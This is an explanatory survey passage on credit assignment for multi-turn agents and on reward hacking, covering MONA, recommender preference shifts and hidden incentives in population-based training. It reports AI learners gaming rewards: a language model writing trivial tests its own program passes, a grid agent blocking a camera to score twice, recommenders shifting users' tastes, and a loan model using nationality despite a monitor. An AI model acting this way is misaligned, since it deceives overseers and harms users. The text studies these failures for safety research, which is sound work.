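A trainer can also create the comparison by returning to an earlier point and trying a different action. Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues (2026), in *TREEHCA*, do this for agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia:

1. The agent makes several complete attempts at a question.
2. For each turn, the trainer measures how much the turn changed the model's probability of giving the correct answer, which the trainer already knows. A large drop marks a turn worth trying again.
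3. The agent returns to the point just before that turn and tries several alternatives. The trainer picks one at random, favouring those that make the correct answer more likely, and the agent completes it.
4. The trainer works backwards from the final scores, giving each turn a weighted average of the results that followed it.

The weights in step 4 correct for the choice in step 3. If the trainer is three times as likely to pick one alternative as another, the favoured one will be three times as common in the data as it should be, so the trainer gives it a third of the weight. Both steps draw on hindsight credit assignment, which scores an action by how much more likely it is among successful attempts.

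For models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, this method answered 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points more questions correctly than GRPO. The gains are small, but on questions that require several searches they were larger than the variation between three training runs. In a single run that tested the parts separately, the full method answered 51.8% of questions correctly, compared with 49.6% when it chose turns the same way but used another method's rule to assign credit. Training took 9% to 11% longer than with another branching method.

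Returning to an earlier point is easy here because a search doesn't change Wikipedia. It is harder once an agent has sent an email or edited a database. Zhang points out that giving the model its earlier text again doesn't restore the outside world, and that the text may leave out facts that affect the result. For example, a booking system may sometimes be overloaded without the agent's record showing when. If the agent tends to retry when the system has recovered, retrying will look useful even if waiting would have worked just as well. With only the record and the final result, the trainer may be unable to tell whether an action helped or did harm.

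### When spreading credit evenly works better

The methods above assume that finding the important turns will improve learning. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, tested a simple way of finding these turns, and it did worse than giving every turn the same credit. They used simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent changes a shop's database and a program checks the result. In each of five runs, they collected one batch of attempts and trained several copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on it, varying only the reward or how they divided it among turns. The table shows how much of the required change to the database each copy got right on new tasks.

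| Training | Required changes made correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 52.2% |
| Success or failure | 48.4% |
| Partial score, equal credit for every turn | 56.3% |
| Partial score, credit on turns with visible progress | 51.0% |
| Partial score, credit on random turns | 51.3% (four runs) |

In all five runs, putting the credit on turns with visible progress worked worse than spreading it evenly. It also worked no better than putting the same credit on random turns.

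The checking program credits only database changes that count as progress. To exchange an item, an agent has to look up the customer, find the order, find the replacement product and then record the exchange. Successful attempts needed 5 to 8 such calls, but in 98% of attempts only one turn made a change that counted. The earlier calls only read information, so they earned no credit, although the final call needed the order and product numbers they returned. Crediting only the turn that changed the database therefore leaves out most of the necessary calls. Crediting a random turn is usually no worse, because it also covers at most one of them.

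The visible progress at each turn is an immediate reward, so a rule that uses it alone undervalues looking up an order, just as a myopic learner undervalues "invest". The usual remedy is to credit each turn with the return from that point on. If all the progress comes in the last call, every turn has the same return and so gets equal credit. Zhou and colleagues tried this remedy on a different set of tool-use tasks, with five runs, and it did better than crediting only the turns with visible progress and about as well as equal credit.

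These tasks come from BFCL, whose checker inspects the software after every turn of the conversation. Even so, the checker could detect only about 2 of the 5 or 6 necessary steps. Success was again higher with equal credit, by 3.6 points over credit on the detectable steps and by 3.4 points over credit on random steps.

Equal credit does better partly because it gives out more credit in total. In the main experiment, every turn got the full advantage, whereas the concentrated methods divided one advantage among their chosen turns. The researchers limited the size of each update, but they also ran a more direct test with a model from another family, keeping the total credit the same. Over 20 runs, putting all the credit on one turn gave a success rate 4.8 points lower than spreading it over every turn. The gap was 1.7 points when the credit was spread over about three visible steps, and it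 disappeared when the credit was spread over all the tool calls. Giving every turn the full amount instead of a share added another 3.3 points.

In a small artificial task, Zhou and colleagues varied the share of necessary steps visible to the checker. Concentrating credit became the better choice only when that share reached about 80%.

These results are compatible with the success of VETTA, GiGPO and TreeHCA, because none of those methods relies on visible progress alone. A learned value can credit a lookup if success becomes more likely after it. GiGPO keeps the credit for the whole attempt and adds to it, and TreeHCA passes final results back to every turn. Their gains could still come partly from larger updates or from covering more of the necessary turns. Zhou and colleagues recommend checking this by moving the same credit to random turns and seeing whether the gain disappears.

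Their own results have important limits. Each real-model comparison covers a single policy update, so it doesn't show what happens over a full training run. The positive results come from two benchmarks. In a set of telecom tasks, the partial scores gave too little information to separate the methods, and a 4-billion-parameter model completed the necessary calls too rarely for the division of credit to matter. The tests were also noisy. Some scores changed by more than 10 points when the researchers retested the same trained models, so they compared methods only within the same round of testing.

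The single update matters most for the finding that a success-or-failure reward made the model worse. Zhu and colleagues trained over many updates with rewards for task success, and their models improved on all four tasks when given enough turns.

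## What learners do when trained for later reward

Training for later reward teaches a learner to change the situations it will meet, which is often what the designer wants. For example, a shopkeeper charges a fair price today because it keeps customers loyal, and they will spend more over time. But training reinforces any action that raises later reward, whether or not the designer would approve of how it works. If the reward comes from users' clicks or a sensor, the learner can increase it by changing the users or interfering with the sensor.

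### Recommending for the long term

In *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) tested training for long-term engagement on YouTube, which had about a billion users. For each visit to the home page, the existing system picked a few hundred candidate videos and ranked them partly by their predicted immediate engagement. The researchers replaced this prediction with an estimate of engagement over several days. They called their method SlateQ, after the "slate" of videos that a user sees.

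When a user clicks on a video, SlateQ's training target is the engagement with that video plus a discounted estimate of the value of the next visit. To get that estimate, SlateQ multiplies the long-term value of each video on the next slate by the chance that the user clicks on it, then adds up the results. This is a temporal-difference (TD) target, as in Sarsa. The discount depends on the time between visits. If a day's wait multiplies the value of the next visit by 0.9, a week's wait multiplies it by 0.9⁷, or about 0.48.

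For three weeks, a small share of users got recommendations from the long-term model. It had the same network design and inputs as the myopic one, so the main difference was its longer time horizon. Engagement was consistently higher with the long-term model, and the difference was statistically significant. Better recommendations could have caused this, but so could a change in what people wanted to watch. The test measured only engagement, which isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

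Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, study the second possibility. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more videos suit them, so a system that maximizes long-term engagement gets more of it by moving users towards those tastes. The researchers simulated users whose preferences change with what they see and expect to see. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, which let the recommender get more engagement from them.

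The table gives the total value of the items users chose, judged separately by their preferences at the time, the preferences they started with, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
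| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-term training raised engagement by 31%, but judged by the users' initial preferences, their choices had slightly negative value. The myopic recommender had no incentive to change users' preferences, but its recommendations still shifted them in the same direction, though less strongly.

The "penalty" versions added the last two columns to the reward, which partly explains their higher scores there. More surprisingly, the long-term learner gained the most from this change. Once the reward counted the users' other possible preferences, looking ahead helped the learner satisfy them. The incentive to shift preferences therefore came from combining foresight with a reward that did not account for the shift.

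Carroll and colleagues used simulated users and chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often real recommenders manipulate users. The penalty is also crude because it discourages any departure from the two sets of reference preferences, including a user's discovery of something they are glad to have found.

### Reward hacking in one step or several

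*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) divides reward hacking into two kinds. In *single-step reward hacking*, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot gets a good rating for telling a user what the user wants to hear. In *multi-step reward hacking*, an undesired strategy earns a high return over several steps, at least two of which are each necessary for that return but not sufficient alone.

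A recommender system can hack its reward over several steps by shifting a user's preferences. A recommendation that changes someone's taste may earn little reward until later recommendations exploit the change. An overseer who looks at each recommendation separately may see nothing wrong. In other tasks, early steps can make the evaluation of later steps less reliable.

A myopic learner has no incentive to take a first step that earns no immediate reward. This kept it from investing in the two-state example, but it also protects against multi-step hacking. It is hard to keep this protection while still getting the learner to invest.

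### An overseer's foresight

Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, or MONA. The reward for an action has two parts. The first, rᴵ, is the ordinary immediate reward. The second, rᴬ, is *approval*, an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, another model or a program. In state s, the learner picks the action a with the largest

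rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

An ordinary learner would use its own estimate of later rewards in place of the approval reward rᴬ. Approval is a kind of reward shaping, but it doesn't have to be potential-based, because the learner never adds it up over several steps.

An overseer who knows that state B is worth 5 gives "invest" an approval of 5, so a MONA learner invests. Suppose that state A has a third action, "tamper", which gives no reward but leads to a state where the learner can overwrite its score with 100. An ordinary learner that discovers this will come to value tampering at 100, while a MONA learner values it at whatever the overseer forecasts. Even an overseer who doesn't recognize the action as tampering will give it an approval of 0 if it seems to serve no purpose, so the learner still invests.

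A MONA learner finds the best policy if the forecasts match that policy's values. If they match a less skilled expert's values, it does at least as well as that expert. The same holds for the immediate scores in an earlier section.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove a theorem about incentives. It uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. A learner has a *control incentive* over a quantity if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that quantity, to a reward it is trying to maximize. The proof traces the paths:

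1. In ordinary training, an action affects the state that follows it, which affects every later state and reward. All those rewards count towards the return, so the learner has a control incentive over all of them.
2. In MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval for the present action count. The learner has a control incentive over those two rewards and the state that the action directly produces, but not over anything later.

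The learner can still gain by influencing the approval it receives, for instance by making an action look more useful than it is. The theorem also depends on a diagram with no arrow from later outcomes to the approval.

### Tests that are too easy

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a language model by giving a Gemini 1.5 Flash model programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote ten tests, which another model scored for validity and correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. The first model then wrote a program, and its reward for this step depended on how many of its own tests the program passed. The test score counted a tenth as much as the program score.

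In one problem, the model must write a program that decides whether a triangle is isosceles. Suppose it first writes ten correct tests for which the answer is always "true". A program that always answers "true" passes them all, so the total reward is 0.1 for the tests plus 1 for the program, or 1.1. If the model instead writes varied tests and its honest attempt at the program passes eight of them, the total is 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9. Ordinary training passes credit from the program back to the tests, so it favours the easy tests. MONA gives both sets of tests the same 0.1, so it favours neither.

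Both methods used the same scores, and the researchers ran each one ten times. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA model, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. Both models tried writing trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this behavior.

The approval here was far from perfect, because the scoring model ignored coverage. The MONA model did well partly because it already wrote reasonably varied tests and nothing in its training discouraged this. The researchers had also told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that it had room to improve, and they think this affected what it explored and learned.

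### A blocked camera

The second experiment used a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera pointed at the hole ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Each box that went in earned a reward of 1, and each step subtracted 0.01. If the agent first blocked the camera's view with a box, it could score twice.

Suppose the intended route takes 10 steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 30. The first has a return of 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and the second has a return of 2 − 0.30 = 1.70, so an ordinary learner that finds the second route will prefer it. The extra reward comes many steps after the agent starts moving the box towards the camera.

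Farquhar and colleagues used the values of a policy that does the task as intended as the approval. A learner that looked one step ahead with this approval also did the task as intended, while learners with longer horizons blocked the camera. The researchers then added noise to the approval to imitate an overseer with poor foresight. The learner now needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for the task and too short for the hack. Finding such a horizon was easy because the researchers knew what the hack looked like, and it would be harder for a designer who can't recognize the hack.

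The team also trained a neural network on this task with PPO. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) summarizes the data they released. By the end of ordinary training, the agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never hacked the reward and behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes.

### When approval depends on outcomes

A designer could try to save the overseer some work by letting the task run and using the result as the approval. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a third experiment, on loan decisions. Ordinary training had led a model to use applicants' nationality despite a monitor, and MONA had prevented this. When the result of the task served as the approval, the hacking returned.

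In this version, a frozen copy of the model, which was no longer trained, completed the task after each first step, and its final score became the approval for that step. The learner could no longer gain by setting up its own later steps, but it could still gain by setting up the steps the frozen copy would take. If the first step set up a hack that the copy carried out, even unknowingly, the approval rose with the score. In the programming task, a frozen model would pass more tests if the tests were easy, so this kind of approval would again favour easy tests.

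Several methods in earlier sections also score reasoning steps or turns by the task's eventual outcome. Their scores include any errors in the final reward, so they bring back the incentive that MONA removes. Scoring each step therefore doesn't prevent multi-step hacking by itself. It matters whether the score comes from someone's judgement of the step or from what happened afterwards.

The safest form of approval rewards an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally, but this limits the learner to plans that the overseer could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better for the overseer to judge how useful the action would be if the learner continued the task, without seeing what the learner does next. The overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders who are good at forecasting the learner's reward would also forecast the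 reward from a hack, so the overseer might unknowingly approve the hack. At the other extreme, the overseer watches the real outcome and copies the calculation that ordinary training would make, which gives no protection.

Heath began to test this range in the camera task by training the overseer too. One classifier predicts how likely an action is to belong to the intended behaviour, another does the same for the hack, and the approval is the difference between the two predictions. In the best run with a calibrated classifier, the agent never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

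That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and the agent mostly failed to do anything useful. An agent that can barely push a box into a hole is unlikely to have learned to block the camera first, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The second classifier also needs examples of the hack, but MONA is attractive mainly because the overseer doesn't have to recognize a hack.

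### Plans that surprise the overseer

MONA also prevents the learner from finding good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played "Move 37" against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it low approval. In Go, ruling out such moves would be only a disadvantage, because the rules define winning exactly and a surprising plan that wins is a good plan. When the reward may be wrong, a surprising plan with a high return could be a discovery or a hack, and the overseer may not be able to tell which.

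MONA also gives the overseer more work, because someone has to judge a marketing plan in advance, whereas in ordinary training a company can wait to see whether the plan works and then reward the result. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose hacks people could usually detect and correct. They advised developers to monitor their systems more closely first, but warned that training a model on a monitor's verdicts can teach it to avoid detection instead of behaving well.

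MONA gives no protection against single-step hacking. In the programming task, the model could, in one step, write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. A chatbot can also flatter a user in a single reply. Designers can make the steps smaller so that the overseer can judge each one accurately, but the overseer then has more steps to judge. If a single step is long enough to contain a whole plan, MONA can't stop the learner from optimizing that plan.

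Designers can also let a learner look a few steps ahead before it relies on approval. Looking further ahead usually improves performance and increases the risk of hacking, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues describe a small problem in which a learner that looks one step ahead gets a return of 91 and one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. This happens if one path has rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and the other has −1, 10 and −100. The first path has the higher total after one step, the second after two, and the first again after all three. A myopic learner can follow a long plan by chance in the same way if every step happens to look good, so MONA can't guarantee that no multi-step hack will occur.

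### Whether myopic training gives myopic behaviour

The word "myopic" can describe how a designer trains a learner or how the learner chooses its actions. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training doesn't lead to myopic choices. To earn high approval on a long task, a learner has to choose actions that the overseer expects to work out well, and one way to find them is to plan ahead. Language models do something similar when they write coherent paragraphs, even though their basic training is to predict the next token.

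Ngo supports the argument with a formula. Let M(s, a) be the approval for an action, and suppose that it leads to state s′. An ordinary learner will have M as its best action values if its reward is

M(s, a) − γ × (the largest M(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

In the two-state example with γ = 1, let the approvals be the best action values: 1 for "take", 5 for "invest", 5 for "collect" and −5 for "waste". The formula gives "invest" a reward of 5 − 5 = 0 and leaves the other three values unchanged, so the results are the original rewards. Myopic training on the approvals and ordinary training on the rewards therefore favour the same policy, and a learner could carry out that policy by planning in either case.

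This is a good reason to doubt that MONA produces a learner that ignores the future, but a weaker objection to the claim that MONA removes the reward for hacking. The original rewards can be recovered from the approvals only if the approvals match the true action values. For "tamper", the overseer's approval was 0 and the action value was 100, so the two kinds of training favour different policies. Ngo replies that an overseer who can judge long, complicated plans must predict what the learner will do later, and that the learner's plans could manipulate the overseer through those predictions. If so, MONA's protection depends on whether the overseer can judge a plan without being manipulated by it.

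Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model may pursue hacks for reasons their training didn't create, such as a "character" it acquired elsewhere. *Open Problems with Myopia* makes the same distinction between myopic training and myopic thinking. It treats deception as giving up reward now to get more later, and warns that limiting how far ahead the learner looks may not rule it out.

Even a learner with a discount factor of 0 can end up acting for later reward if something else in its training looks further ahead. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game in which the reward depends on the learner's present action and its previous one:

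| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A myopic learner should therefore defect every time and average −0.5, even though always cooperating would average 0. Learners trained by REINFORCE with γ = 0 almost always defected, as intended.

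The researchers then added an outer loop, *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. A learner that cooperates with probability p has an average reward of 0.5p − 0.5, which rises with p, so the outer loop kept the learners that cooperated more, even though the inner training pushed each one towards defecting. The outer loop had this effect even when it compared only the rewards from a single round, because a learner that cooperates in one round probably also cooperated in the round before, which raises its current reward.

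A company can create an outer loop without meaning to. If it trains several myopic recommenders and keeps the one with the most engagement after three months, it is selecting for long-term effects, including any on users' tastes. Setting the discount factor to 0 does not prevent this, because it controls only the inner training.

Krueger and colleagues found that Q-learning with γ = 0 could fail without an outer loop. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Its input didn't include its previous action, so it couldn't separate out the part of its reward that came from the previous round. Because it usually repeated its last action, it mostly compared cooperating after cooperating, worth 0, with defecting after defecting, worth −0.5.

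A remedy called *context swapping* moves the learners between several copies of the environment, so that one learner's cooperation benefits the next learner to arrive. In the game, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although it sometimes remained as high as 20% with small populations.

It didn't work in a simulated news recommender, where each recommendation changed users' interests and how often they came back. Population-based training made the recommender better at predicting clicks, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. At the same accuracy, above 60%, recommenders from population-based training changed their users more than the others did. The simulation already included these effects on users, so the experiment tested whether the outer loop would increase them.
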